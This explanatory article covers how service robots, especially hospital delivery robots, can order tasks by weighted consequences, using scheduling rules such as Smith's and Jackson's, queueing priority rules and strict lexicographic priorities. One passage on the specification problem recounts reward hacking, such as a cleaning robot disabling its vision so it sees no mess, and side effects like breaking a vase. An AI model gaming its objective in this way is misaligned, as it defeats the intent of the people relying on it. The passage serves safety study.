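# How Service Robots Can Rank Tasks by Their Consequences, and Why the Ranking Is Hard to Specify

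## What does a robot decide when it ranks tasks by their consequences?

A service robot does useful work for people outside factory production. Some carry medicines between hospital departments; others vacuum living rooms or clean the floors of public buildings. A robot that does one job at a time will sometimes have several requests waiting, so it needs a rule for choosing which to do first. The simplest rule is first come, first served. A more ambitious rule ranks the tasks by what would happen if the robot did each one late, failed at it, or caused damage while doing it.

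The definition of a service robot has an unclear boundary. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines it as a robot in personal or professional use that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". Its 2012 definition also excluded industrial automation. The 2021 version dropped that clause, according to *World Robotics*, the annual market report of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents the industry. IFR still sorts service robots by what people use them for. The unclear boundary hardly matters in hospitals, since IEEE's *Service robots* gives a medication-delivery robot as a standard example of a professional service robot. The same machine set up to help in a home would count as a personal one.

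### Where these robots work

Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, a category that includes far more than hospital robots. The count covers 238 suppliers, and IFR does not extrapolate to the whole industry, so the true total is presumably higher.

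Diligent Robotics (2026) says Moxi, its wheeled robot with an arm, is used in more than 25 US hospitals. Children's Hospital Los Angeles now has three Moxis, which have made over 40,000 deliveries there. In Moscow, six robots in two hospitals made 4,590 deliveries in three months of 2026. *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026), from the city's news agency, Агентство «Москва», breaks these down into 2,851 laboratory runs, 1,170 pharmacy runs and 569 of other kinds. Each robot averaged between eight and nine deliveries a day. At that rate, a robot may well have no requests waiting for much of its shift, and ranking matters only when several requests arrive close together.

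When several tasks come up at once, a delay to one can matter much more than a delay to another. *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots* (Quirke, 2026) describes a Swiss hospital that the lift maker Schindler refitted so that robots could move laundry, food, medical equipment and waste around it more easily. Delivering medical equipment late could do more harm than removing waste late.

### Four requests on a ward

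A task is one piece of work with a definite end, such as bringing linen to a room. The robot's planner, the software that chooses what to do next, compares possible plans by an objective, which is a quantity it tries to minimize or maximize. The objective could be total waiting time or battery charge used, but neither reflects the tasks' consequences. To include those, a designer gives each task a weight, a number that sets how much one unit of delay, failure or damage counts for that task. Priority classes, which are labels such as "critical" or "routine" that many tasks share, are cruder because they put one task ahead of another without specifying by how much.

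Suppose a ward robot can do one thing at a time and has four requests waiting:

| Request | Minutes needed | Weight per minute of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for a patient with sepsis | 12 | 20 |
| Spill in a corridor | 4 | 8 |
| Blood sample to the laboratory | 6 | 6 |
| Clean linen | 10 | 1 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real ward. The antibiotics have by far the largest weight because sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Somebody could slip on the spill and fall. A late blood sample delays a diagnosis, and the linen can usually wait.

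A weight works like an exchange rate. With the figures above, one minute of delay to the antibiotics counts as much as twenty minutes of delay to the linen. To score a plan, one takes the minutes until the robot finishes each task, multiplies them by that task's weight, and adds up the results. The unit is the weighted minute. With only the antibiotics and the linen in the queue, there are two possible plans:

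- Antibiotics first: they arrive at minute 12 and cost 12 × 20 = 240. The linen arrives at minute 22 and costs 22 × 1 = 22. The total is 262 weighted minutes.
- Linen first: it arrives at minute 10 and costs 10. The antibiotics arrive at minute 22 and cost 440. The total is 450.

So the robot should take the antibiotics first. When all four requests are included, there are 24 possible orders, and the one with the lowest total starts with the spill instead.

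The arithmetic assumes that all four requests are there at minute zero and no more come in. It also assumes that each task takes the same time wherever it falls in the order, although a real robot's travel time depends on where it has just been. A fixed weight per minute counts the thirtieth minute of delay as much as the first. That is probably close enough for linen, but it is wrong for a blood sample that becomes useless after a certain time, because almost all the harm occurs at that moment.

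### Late, failed, or harmful along the way

The weights in the table account only for the harm from lateness. Failing to complete a task causes a different harm, which isn't necessarily proportional to the harm from delay. If the robot delivers the blood sample twenty minutes late, the doctor waits twenty minutes longer, but if it loses the tube, the patient needs another blood draw and the process starts again, perhaps hours later when somebody notices. The difference is small for linen, because if a bag never arrives, somebody can fetch another.

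*HMR-ODTA* (Verma, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) builds this difference into a simulated hospital. Each robot handles one request at a time, and requests arrive unpredictably, each with a deadline. Missing the deadline adds a penalty for some requests and makes others impossible to complete. The scheduling method assigns requests to robots and sets the order in which each robot handles them. In the simulations, penalties fell by nearly 63% with 40 to 160 tasks and by about half with 160 to 280. The study measured penalties rather than harm to patients, so the value of this reduction depends on how well the penalties reflect that harm.

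A robot can also do harm while it works. It might clip a drip stand on the way to the pharmacy, or park across a doorway that a trolley needs. This harm has little to do with how important the errand is, since a robot carrying linen hits a frail patient just as hard as the same robot carrying antibiotics. Giving the linen a weight of 1 means that its delay hardly matters, and the planner should not use the same weight as a measure of the risk of harm during a linen run.

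For the same reason, a robot has to decide how carefully to do each task as well as what order to do them in. It has to choose how fast to drive, how much room to give people, whether to check the label on the drawer again before leaving, and whether to stop and ask a nurse. For example, Diligent Robotics' founder, Andrea Thomaz, said that the first generation of Moxi often had to move conservatively in busy hallways. The company expects the new model's faster perception to let it move less conservatively without being less safe.

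Care and order affect each other because care takes time. Suppose the ward robot delivers the antibiotics first and drives more slowly, so that the trip takes 15 minutes instead of 12. The antibiotics and everything behind them then arrive three minutes later. The four weights add up to 35, so the extra care adds 3 × 35 = 105 weighted minutes of delay. Three extra minutes on the linen, delivered last, would add only 3. Slow driving therefore adds more weighted delay at the front of the queue than at the end, even though the robot passes the same people in the corridor.

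The best order for the tasks depends only on the ratios between their weights, so it stays the same if a designer doubles all four. But the right amount of care changes, because doubling the penalty for delay without changing the penalty for a collision doubles the benefit of hurrying relative to the collision risk. A set of weights can therefore be good for sorting the queue and still be useless, or dangerous, for choosing a speed.

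### Two meanings of "impact"

People who write about this use the word "impact" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In one sense, a task has a high impact if a lot depends on it. The request for antibiotics is high-impact and the one for linen is low-impact, and the robot should favour high-impact tasks. In the other sense, impact is how much the robot disturbs its surroundings, and the robot should keep it low.

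A task's importance does not determine how much the robot disturbs its surroundings. Delivering antibiotics matters a great deal but changes almost nothing on the ward except the position of one small bag. A robot delivering linen, a much less important task, may shove two chairs and a walking frame aside to get the trolley through. An instruction to "prioritise by impact" could therefore mean nearly opposite things to a hospital manager and to a safety researcher. It is clearer to use "weight" for the importance of a task and "side effect" for a change the robot makes to its surroundings that the task did not call for. Mopping up the spill changes the corridor, but this is not a side effect because the task calls for it. Researchers have also tried to write general formulas, known as impact measures, for how much a robot changes the world. These always concern disturbance rather than importance.

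### The office-cleaning robot and the specification problem

Much of the vocabulary for ranking tasks by their consequences goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sets out five ways machine learning systems can cause accidents and illustrates them with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark paper".

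In its best-known example, a robot that earns reward only for cleaning, or only for moving a box across the room, may knock over a vase in its way because going straight through is quicker. The objective has no term for the vase, so breaking it doesn't lower the score, and even a tiny gain in speed makes knocking it over the higher-scoring choice. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot could also damage the electrical sockets, the walls, or anything else in the office, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption.

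Their other examples show different failures. A robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose. A robot should throw away stray candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it cannot ask the staff about each object. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Habits it picked up in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues had in mind mostly systems that learn from reward. The vase problem also applies to hand-written planners, since any planner that optimises an objective gives no weight to whatever the objective leaves out.

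The general difficulty, called the specification problem, is writing an objective that matches what people want in situations the designer did not foresee. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that people who give a machine a goal usually want it to reach that goal within implicit safety constraints. On the ward, those constraints cover how the robot should rank tasks as well as what it should avoid breaking. The spill, the blood sample and the linen have weights of 8, 6 and 1, but each could deserve a higher one. The spill might be right outside the room of a patient who is just learning to walk again. The blood sample might come from the patient with sepsis, whose doctor needs the result to choose the next drug. The linen might be the only thing keeping a bed empty while somebody waits in the emergency department. Each of these cases is easy to fix once someone has thought of it, but there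 are always others that nobody has thought of yet.

Even moderately wrong values can lead a robot to choose the wrong task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a household robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 3. If the values are simplified to one point per room, a robot with time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms will clean the attic and the bedroom, even though the kitchen is worth more than both together (3 against 2.5). If the bedroom's true value were a little over 2, the simplification would do no harm in this choice, because the attic and bedroom together would be worth more than the kitchen.

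A 2016 post on the blog Conscious Entities, responding to the cleaning-robot paper, argued that knowing how people want their office in every possible circumstance takes a human level of understanding, but that in practice one could get by with a robot whose job is much more limited and stereotyped. Hospitals have taken roughly this approach. With the delivery robots described in Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026), a member of staff swipes a badge, loads a locked bin and picks a destination, and the robot drives there. Such a robot doesn't have to decide whether a phone on the floor is rubbish. But narrowing the job helps much less with ranking tasks. Whether the linen can wait depends on who is about to need the bed, and the robot can't take that into account unless a person or another system supplies the information.

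## How do weights become an order of work?

The total in the ward example is the sum of each task's weight times its finishing time. Scheduling theorists call it the weighted completion time. Smith (1956), in *Various optimizers for single-stage production*, showed that this total is lowest when the robot does the tasks in order of weight divided by duration, from the highest ratio to the lowest. The planner can therefore sort the tasks instead of computing the total for every possible order, of which there are about 3.6 million for ten requests and about 1.3 trillion for fifteen.

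### Swapping two neighbours

The proof needs only two neighbouring tasks, and Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, present it in a few lines. Suppose the robot is free at minute t and is about to do task 1 and then task 2. The tasks take p₁ and p₂ minutes and have weights w₁ and w₂. Together they contribute one of two amounts to the total:

- Task 1 first: w₁(t + p₁) + w₂(t + p₁ + p₂)
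- Task 2 first: w₂(t + p₂) + w₁(t + p₁ + p₂)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one cancels t and leaves w₂p₁ − w₁p₂, the harm from making task 2 wait for task 1 minus the harm from making task 1 wait for task 2. Swapping the tasks therefore lowers the total whenever w₂p₁ > w₁p₂, or equivalently, whenever w₂/p₂ > w₁/p₁. The swap doesn't affect any other task, because the pair fills the same stretch of time in either order.

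If an order doesn't follow the ratios, some task comes right before one with a higher ratio. Swapping the two lowers the total, so that order wasn't the best. The best order must therefore run from the highest ratio to the lowest, though tasks with equal ratios can go in any order.

The rule becomes "shortest task first" when all the weights are equal, and "highest weight first" when all the durations are equal. Lenstra and Shmoys also show that the robot gains nothing by interrupting a task or standing idle if all the tasks are available at the start.

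### Why the antibiotics wait for the mop

On the ward the ratios are 8/4 = 2 for the spill, 20/12 = 1.67 for the antibiotics, 6/6 = 1 for the blood sample and 1/10 = 0.1 for the linen. Here is how Smith's rule compares with two simpler ones:

| Rule | Order | Weighted minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio first | Spill, antibiotics, sample, linen | 32 + 320 + 132 + 32 = 516 |
| Highest weight first | Antibiotics, spill, sample, linen | 240 + 128 + 132 + 32 = 532 |
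| Shortest first | Spill, sample, linen, antibiotics | 32 + 60 + 20 + 640 = 752 |

The spill goes first because delaying it would do more harm. If the robot fetches the antibiotics first, the spill waits an extra 12 minutes, which adds 12 × 8 = 96 units of harm. If it mops first, the antibiotics wait an extra 4 minutes, which adds 4 × 20 = 80. The ratio measures how much harm the robot stops per minute of work, so a quick job can score higher than a slower one that matters more.

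The margin is small, though, and the antibiotics would go first if their weight were 25 or if mopping took 5 minutes. A nurse might also object to any plan in which a robot mops the floor while a patient with sepsis waits. If the hospital agrees, it needs a strict order, under which no amount of lower-class work can outweigh the antibiotics. Shortest-first does much worse than the other two rules because it leaves the antibiotics until minute 32.

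*The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) gives the exact worst case for a planner that misestimates task durations. The bound depends on α, the largest factor of underestimation multiplied by the largest factor of overestimation. For one robot, sorting by estimated ratios produces a total at most √α times the best possible. If estimates can be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, α is 4 and the total is at most double the best possible. No other deterministic rule can have a better guarantee, even one that uses the value of α. The worst case arises when all the tasks have the same estimated ratio and the ones that turn out to be slow go first.

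Typical losses can be far smaller than the guaranteed limit. Suppose the planner assumed mopping would take 4 minutes, but it takes 6. The planned order then totals 586 weighted minutes, about 4% more than the best order's 562. The guaranteed limit for an error of that size (α = 1.5) is 22%.

The rule is also less exact for a fleet. If each robot takes the next task on the sorted list as soon as it is free, the total can be up to about 21% above the best possible, even when the durations are known exactly. Ayalon and Cohen take that figure from an older result by Kawaguchi and Kyan.

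### Deadlines and harm that speeds up

A fixed weight per minute doesn't suit the blood sample, which loses its value at a certain moment. One alternative is to give each task a deadline and measure its lateness, which is the finishing time minus the deadline. Doing the tasks in order of deadline, earliest first, keeps the greatest lateness as small as possible. J. R. Jackson published this rule in 1955, and it can also be proved by swapping neighbouring tasks. If any order meets every deadline, this one does, and the planner can find it without knowing how long the tasks take.

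Suppose the deadlines on the ward are minute 10 for the spill, 15 for the sample, 30 for the antibiotics and 120 for the linen. Smith's order delivers the sample at minute 22, seven minutes late. Jackson's order is spill, sample, antibiotics, linen, and everything arrives on time. Its total is 564 weighted minutes, compared with 516 for Smith's order, because the antibiotics now wait behind the sample. Smith's order is better if a late sample only means a delay, but Jackson's is better if a late sample is worthless.

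Jackson's rule has no weights, so once the robot has to miss a deadline, a late minute counts the same for linen as for antibiotics. Eugene Lawler's 1973 extension accounts for the difference. The planner finds the task that would do the least harm if it finished last, schedules it last, and repeats this for the remaining tasks. This minimises the worst single harm, as long as harm never decreases with delay, but it doesn't minimise the sum of the harms.

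Harm that speeds up causes a more basic problem for the sum. The start time t cancelled out of the swap above only because harm grew steadily. If harm instead grows with the square of the finishing time, the antibiotics should go first when the pair starts before minute 10, and the spill should go first when it starts after minute 10. The right order of two tasks can therefore depend on when the robot gets to them, so there is no fixed ratio to sort by.

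Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a partial answer for requests that keep arriving at random. Let c be the penalty for each minute a task waits, and μ the rate at which the robot would finish such tasks if it did nothing else, or one divided by their average duration. The product cμ is then weight over duration again. When c is constant and durations are random in a suitable way, always working on the task with the highest cμ is optimal. The generalised cμ rule, which Van Mieghem introduced in 1995, replaces c with the task's current penalty per minute. A request for antibiotics could start at 20 per minute and climb while it waits.

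Van Mieghem argued that this rule is optimal in a limit where tasks arrive and finish extremely fast and the server is almost always busy. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) identifies steps missing from his proof and supplies conditions under which the result holds, and *Asymptotic optimality of the generalized cμ rule under model uncertainty* (2020) extends the result to cases where the model is in doubt. But the Moscow hospital robots make so few deliveries a day that they are far from that limit.

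*Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) shows with a simple example that the rule can go badly wrong away from the limit. Suppose a task's delay cost is zero until its deadline and very high afterwards. Because the rule looks only at the current cost, it gives the task priority only after it is already late.

To fix this, they use the cost the task will have a little later. The priority becomes μ times the expected cost at a random future moment, on average 1/(μ − λ) ahead, where λ is the rate at which that kind of task arrives. Say the robot could make ten sample runs an hour. If four requests arrive per hour, it looks 10 minutes ahead on average, and if eight arrive, 30 minutes. Ten minutes before the deadline, a sample would count at about 37% of its after-deadline cost in the quiet hour and about 72% in the busy one. The busy-hour figure should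 be higher, because the robot has to start earlier to be on time.

Gurushankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LookAhead*, later proved that this is the best rule of its type when there are two classes of task, one with rising costs and one with constant costs. In one of their simulated settings, it cut the average cost by 41–56% compared with other rules. The proof assumes that the robot can drop a task midway and return to it later, which is awkward when it is carrying a bag of antibiotics. The robot can instead apply the same priorities each time it finishes a task, but the proof doesn't cover that.

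In the hundreds of simulations that Li and colleagues ran, the look-ahead rule always came first or tied for first. In one tie, short tasks with a costly deadline made up 90% of arrivals, and putting them ahead of everything else as soon as they arrived did just as well. A designer could have had that result with two priority classes and no cost curve. This fixed priority did noticeably worse when both classes had deadlines and the deadlines were further off.

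### Travel makes it a routing problem

Travel times can also make Smith's rule fail, because they depend on the order of the tasks. Suppose that going from the spill to the pharmacy takes a minute longer than going there directly. If the robot mops first, that minute delays the antibiotics, the sample and the linen, whose weights add up to 27. The total rises from 516 to 543, so fetching the antibiotics first, with a total of 532, becomes the better plan. The two plans tie when the detour takes about 36 seconds.

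Lenstra and Shmoys exclude this kind of problem from their book because it leads to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Both are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. With weights, the best route also has to reach the important stops early, so it is not necessarily the shortest.

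Surmann and Morales (2002), in *Scheduling Tasks to a Team of Autonomous Mobile Service Robots*, faced this problem in a real building, where three robots moved at up to 0.8 metres per second through 15 corridors on three floors. They treated the orders as a pickup-and-delivery problem with time windows. The same robot had to collect and then deliver each item within the period the customer had chosen, and each robot could carry only a limited number of items. Customers could place orders through a web page at any time, so the software had to keep rescheduling. Surmann and Morales also added a condition unrelated to efficiency, that a new order should change the existing schedule only moderately so that people could still plan around it.

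NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a robot's actual problem may be much easier. A ward robot with five requests has only 120 possible orders, and a computer can compare them all instantly, even with travel times included. Larger problems may be manageable too. Scheduling tasks that have deadlines and become available at different times is also NP-hard, but Lenstra and Shmoys describe search methods that have handled up to 10,000 tasks, often with very little searching. Fleets are more of a concern, because three robots can divide up and order ten tasks in about 240 million ways.

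### The next request may be the important one

New requests keep coming in, so a robot that takes a job gives up the chance to start something more important a few minutes later. Sometimes that chance is valuable enough that the robot should wait.

Suppose only the linen is in the queue, and a request for antibiotics might come at minute 5. If the robot starts on the linen and the request comes, the antibiotics have to wait until the robot returns. They arrive 17 minutes after the request, which adds 340 weighted minutes to the linen's 10, for a total of 350. If the robot waits until minute 5 instead, the antibiotics arrive 12 minutes after the request and the linen arrives at minute 27, for a total of 240 + 27 = 267. If the request never comes, waiting adds only 5 weighted minutes. The robot should therefore wait if the chance of the request is above roughly 6%.

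The result that idling never helps applies only when every task is there at the start. When tasks arrive later, a planner that ranks only the current queue can make a mistake even with perfect weights. The mistake is worst when a long, unimportant task is the only one waiting. A robot risks much less by starting a linen run if it can turn back halfway.

The 6% rule was easy to work out because there was one possible request at one known time. Normally the planner has to consider every request that might come, when it might come, and what the robot could be doing by then. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (2026) sets up this problem for a group of robots and lets the planner leave a request unassigned to keep a robot free. It defines the ideal objective as the expected cost of everything still to come, but nobody can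 solve it exactly in this setting. The planner also has to estimate the pattern of future requests from past data, and that pattern may change once the robots are in use.

### Leaving things ready for the next task

The way a robot does one task can also make the next one harder. A robot that delivers linen and leaves the empty trolley in the pharmacy doorway has finished its job, but the next trip for antibiotics will take longer. None of the rules so far account for this, because they all treat a task's duration as fixed.

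*Anticipatory Planning* (Dhakal, Talukder and Stein, 2023) proposed an objective that accounts for the next task as well as the current one. A robot can usually complete a task in several ways, each of which leaves the room in a different state. For each end state, the planner adds the cost of reaching it to the average cost of the next task from there, weighted by how likely each task is. It then picks the end state with the lowest sum. In a simple world of blocks, this cut costs by 5%, or by 11% if the robot could also prepare the world beforehand.

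Houses are harder because they have far too many objects and possible next tasks for a robot to work out the average each time. Talukder, Arnob and Stein (2024), in *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments*, trained a neural network to estimate it. Their planner also limits the alternatives it considers to ones involving objects the robot passes on its way. For example, a robot asked for water could carry a cup to the desk or fill a jar, which takes longer but saves later trips to the sink. In one case from the team's post of the same title, the jar reduced the cost of the whole sequence from 2982 to 1655.

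That was a chosen illustration, and the averages are more modest. The team simulated 500 homes with 20 tasks each and 500 restaurants with 40 tasks each. Cost here means the robot's own effort, mostly travel:

| Average cost per task | Homes | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the current task only | 260.1 | 1139.1 |
| Anticipatory planning | 246.1 | 780.6 |
| Prepare first, then plan for the current task only | 155.7 | 727.9 |
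| Prepare first, then anticipatory planning | 154.5 | 654.7 |

Anticipation alone saved 5.38% in the homes and 31.5% in the restaurants. Each home task only involved moving an object, so one task rarely interfered with the next. In the restaurants, the robot also had to wash, serve and make coffee, and a dirty cup could delay several later tasks.

With preparation, the savings rose to 40.6% and 42.5%. In the homes, almost all of the savings came from tidying up in advance, and anticipation then added less than 1%. However, the formula that selects the prepared state ignores the work needed to reach it. Preparation makes most sense for a robot that would otherwise be idle.

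Robots sharing a space can also get in each other's way. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) adds up the expected next-task costs of all the robots, including idle ones. In simulated homes with two robots, this lowered costs by 10.4% compared with planning for the current task only, and by 4.5% compared with robots that anticipated only their own future tasks. In a restaurant with a cook, a server and a cleaner, the reductions were 20.5% and 6.7%. The cleaner working alone gained only 1%. When the cleaner had no tasks of its own and prepared things for the other two, their average cost fell from 507 to 263 seconds.

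So looking ahead seems to help mainly when tasks interfere with each other. These results all come from simulations in which tasks arrive one at a time, and the 2024 study assumes that the robot knows how likely each task is. The planners also decide only how to do the current task, not which task to do first, and every second of the robot's time counts equally, whether or not a patient is waiting. On a ward, the planner would have to multiply each future delay by the weight of the task it holds up. The trolley in the pharmacy doorway would then count for much more than one in front of the linen cupboard.

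### What the sum takes for granted

Smith's rule gives the best order for any weights the designer supplies, but its proof can't show that the weights are right. If the correct weight for the spill was 6 instead of 8, its ratio would drop to 1.5 and the antibiotics should have gone first.

Adding up the harms also treats them as independent. Some kinds of dependence are easy to handle. If the pharmacy won't release the antibiotics until the laboratory has the blood sample, the planner can join the two into one task with a weight of 26 and a duration of 18 minutes, then sort as before. The sample moves up the queue because the antibiotics depend on it. This method always works for simple chains of tasks, but Lenstra and Shmoys show that scheduling becomes NP-hard again when the dependencies are more complex.

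Ordering tasks by weight is harder when the harms overlap. Two nurses might each ask for a spare infusion pump for the same patient. Once one pump arrives, the other hardly matters, but the second request keeps its full weight in the sum until the robot delivers that pump too. The designer could add a special rule for pumps, but would then have to think of every other pair of overlapping requests.

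Finally, adding harms into a single sum assumes that they are all comparable, so enough small harms can equal a large one. Suppose there are twenty small linen errands, each with a weight of 1 and each taking 30 seconds. Their ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, which is higher than the 1.67 of the antibiotics, so Smith's rule puts all twenty first and the patient with sepsis waits ten minutes longer. This order gives the lower total, because delaying the antibiotics adds 200 weighted minutes, while delaying the linen would have added 240. Raising the weight of the antibiotics to 25 would put them first again, but linen errands that took 20 seconds each would still go ahead of them.

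## When should one task come first whatever the weights say?

To stop twenty linen errands from delaying antibiotics for a patient with sepsis, a hospital can keep raising the weight of the antibiotics, or it can use a strict order instead of trading the two off. Under a strict order, the planner compares plans by their critical tasks first and considers routine tasks only to break ties. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries sort words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

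Suppose only the antibiotics on the ward are critical. All plans that deliver them at minute 12 then tie, and Smith's rule sorts the remaining tasks. By the designer's figures, this strict order is 16 weighted minutes worse than using Smith's rule for everything, or 40 worse if the twenty linen errands are included. A hospital that accepts this must think either that the antibiotics' weight of 20 was too low or that no amount of late linen is as bad as a late antibiotic.

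### Constraints and thresholds

A hard constraint excludes plans instead of ranking them. It suits things that must never happen or can't happen together. *Behavior coordination for self-adaptive robots using constraint-based configuration* (Molina and Santamaria, 2021) uses constraints to stop a drone from taking off and landing at the same time. It handles priority separately, with a number based on the source of the request: 1 for the automatic planner, 2 for the human operator and 3 for the safety monitor.

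A threshold sets a level that is good enough. Until the plan reaches that level, the critical goal has strict priority, and beyond it, further improvement counts for nothing. The three rules can give different answers on the same ward:

| Rule | Antibiotics take 12 minutes | Antibiotics take 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order | Antibiotics first | Antibiotics first |
| Constraint: antibiotics by minute 20 | Mop first, antibiotics at minute 16 | No permitted plan |
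| Threshold: antibiotics by minute 20 | Mop first, antibiotics at minute 16 | Antibiotics first |

The right-hand column shows why it is risky to make something a constraint if the robot can't always achieve it. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that, for robots that learn by trial and error, a strict order means the designer needn't know beforehand how much safety is attainable.

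Their method also counts plans as equal if they fall within a small tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of four minutes, the ward robot could mop first. But if it applies the tolerance again after each job, a second spill could delay the antibiotics by another four minutes, and a third by four more. Setting the limit as a fixed clock time avoids this.

Thresholds also have problems. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that some earlier learning methods of this kind never reached their goal. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, report that a cautious but flexible trade-off solved a toy problem about breakable bottles faster than a threshold did. Neither result concerns queues of errands.

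### When a large weight is enough

Ordinary weights can have the same effect as a strict order if the total penalty for routine tasks has a known limit, M. Let d be the smallest difference in critical delay that matters, and suppose plan A has at least d less critical delay than plan B. With a weight of W, critical delay adds at least W × d more to B's total than to A's, while routine tasks can add at most M more to A's total than to B's. Plan A therefore has the lower total whenever W is greater than M/d.

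If the robot never idles, the twenty linen errands add at most 345 weighted minutes to the total, and the smallest possible change in the antibiotics' arrival time is half a minute. Any weight above 345/0.5 = 690 therefore guarantees that the antibiotics take priority. Here, any weight above 24 would be enough, because it already gives the antibiotics a higher ratio than the linen. The bound is higher because it also covers cases in which delaying the antibiotics by half a minute would remove all of the linen's weighted minutes.

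If the queue has no maximum length, M has no limit and no fixed weight is safe. Suppose the robot can put any number of linen orders on one trolley and deliver them all in 10 minutes. Seventeen orders have a ratio of 17/10 = 1.7, just above the antibiotics' 1.67. If the hospital raises the weight of the antibiotics to 1,000, a trolley with 834 orders still goes first. That many linen orders is unrealistic, but a weight chosen for a quiet ward could fail this way during a surge.

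In *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem*, Bangerter, Schindl and colleagues (2026) worked out such a weight for technicians at the French utility EDF. The company wants its teams to complete as many minutes of work as possible, and considers cost only when choosing between plans that achieve this. To calculate M, the researchers assume that every team drives all day on the most expensive roads. For d, they use the greatest common divisor of the job durations, since the total minutes of work can't change by less than that.

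The resulting weight is often so large that it causes rounding errors and slows the optimisation software. With many priority levels, this method becomes unusable. In airline-style rostering by seniority, for example, the weights would have to grow exponentially with the number of crew. The alternative is to solve the problem in stages. The planner first finds the best possible result for the top goal, then adds that result as a constraint and optimises the next goal. On EDF's real data, the staged version found the best-known plan more often than the version with one large weight.

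Bangerter and colleagues' worst case also shows how much driving a strict order can add for little extra work. With ten teams, the strict order would put all of them on the road all day to do ten minutes of work, when one team could do nine minutes without any driving.

### Strict priorities in robot experiments

*SM2ITH* (D'Orazio, Samavi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a Stretch 3, a slow wheeled robot with an arm. The robot had to cross a room and keep its arm extended while one to three people walked across its path. In one scenario it carried a banner, so the arm's position came first. In the other it carried a cup of water as a waiter, so reaching the destination came first and the arm could retract if necessary.

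The strict controller minimised the error on the more important goal, then minimised the error on the other without letting the first error increase. The comparison controller minimised a weighted sum of the same two errors. Both treated avoiding collisions as a hard constraint. Each controller made five runs for every combination of scenario and number of people, 60 runs in all.

With the banner, the controllers had similar average arm error when there were one or two people, but the strict controller's was clearly lower with three. Its largest error was lower in every case. With the cup, it also crossed the room faster and stayed closer to the ideal path. The weights that best imitated the priority differed between scenarios, as one would expect from the M/d argument when the possible costs change.

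The experiment had just five runs per setting, and the results appear only as box plots, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is. The robot also pursued two goals at the same time, so the experiment gives little evidence about which of several errands a robot should do first.

A larger simulation helps to explain when weights fail. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, had a delivery robot make 60 trips to front doors. Its first priority was to avoid kerbs it couldn't climb, and its second was to keep off lawns. They repeated the trips three times with each method:

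| Average per 60 trips | Strict order | Three tuned weight settings |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trips | 56.0 | 49.7–51.0 |
| Failures at a kerb or step | 2.0 | 5.7–8.3 |
| Metres on lawn per trip | 2.60 | 6.34–6.84 |
| Metres driven per trip | 36.9 | 27.4–27.7 |

The strict order did better on both priorities, but the robot drove about 9 metres further per trip. A long route can cross much more lawn than a short one, so a weight that keeps the right order on one trip may not do so on the next. In a test with a robot arm, where the quantities being weighed varied much less, a tuned weighted sum did about as well as the strict method. In another arm test with evenly spaced obstacles, both methods reached 100% success. The weighted sum did so at only one of the weights in the main sweep, while the strict method did so over a ten-thousandfold range of its own setting. So where the range of these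 quantities is stable, a strict order mostly helps by needing less tuning.

### What routine work pays

In a queue, putting critical tasks first makes routine tasks wait longer. Alan Cobham derived a formula for how much longer in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954). It assumes that requests arrive at random and that the robot always finishes the task it has started. A class's load is the share of the robot's time that its tasks take up. If critical work has a load of 0.6 and routine work 0.3, the robot is busy 90% of the time. The average waits are:

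- Critical: W₀ / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 W₀
- Routine: W₀ / [(1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.9)] = 25 W₀
- Everyone, under first come, first served: W₀ / (1 − 0.9) = 10 W₀

Here W₀ is the average time a new request waits for the robot to finish its current task. If W₀ is 4 minutes, critical requests wait 10 minutes and routine ones 100, compared with 40 for everyone under first come, first served.

In either case, a routine request joins a backlog that would take the robot 10 units of time to clear without interruption. But under a strict order, new critical tasks keep arriving and going ahead of the request. They take up 60% of the robot's time, which leaves 40% for the backlog, so clearing it takes 10/0.4 = 25 units.

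Changing the order of tasks can't reduce waiting overall. *Time Dependent Priority Queues* (Kleinrock and Finkelstein, 1967) describes a conservation law under which the average wait, weighted by load, stays the same for a wide class of priority rules. In the example, this average is again (0.6 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 25)/0.9 = 10.

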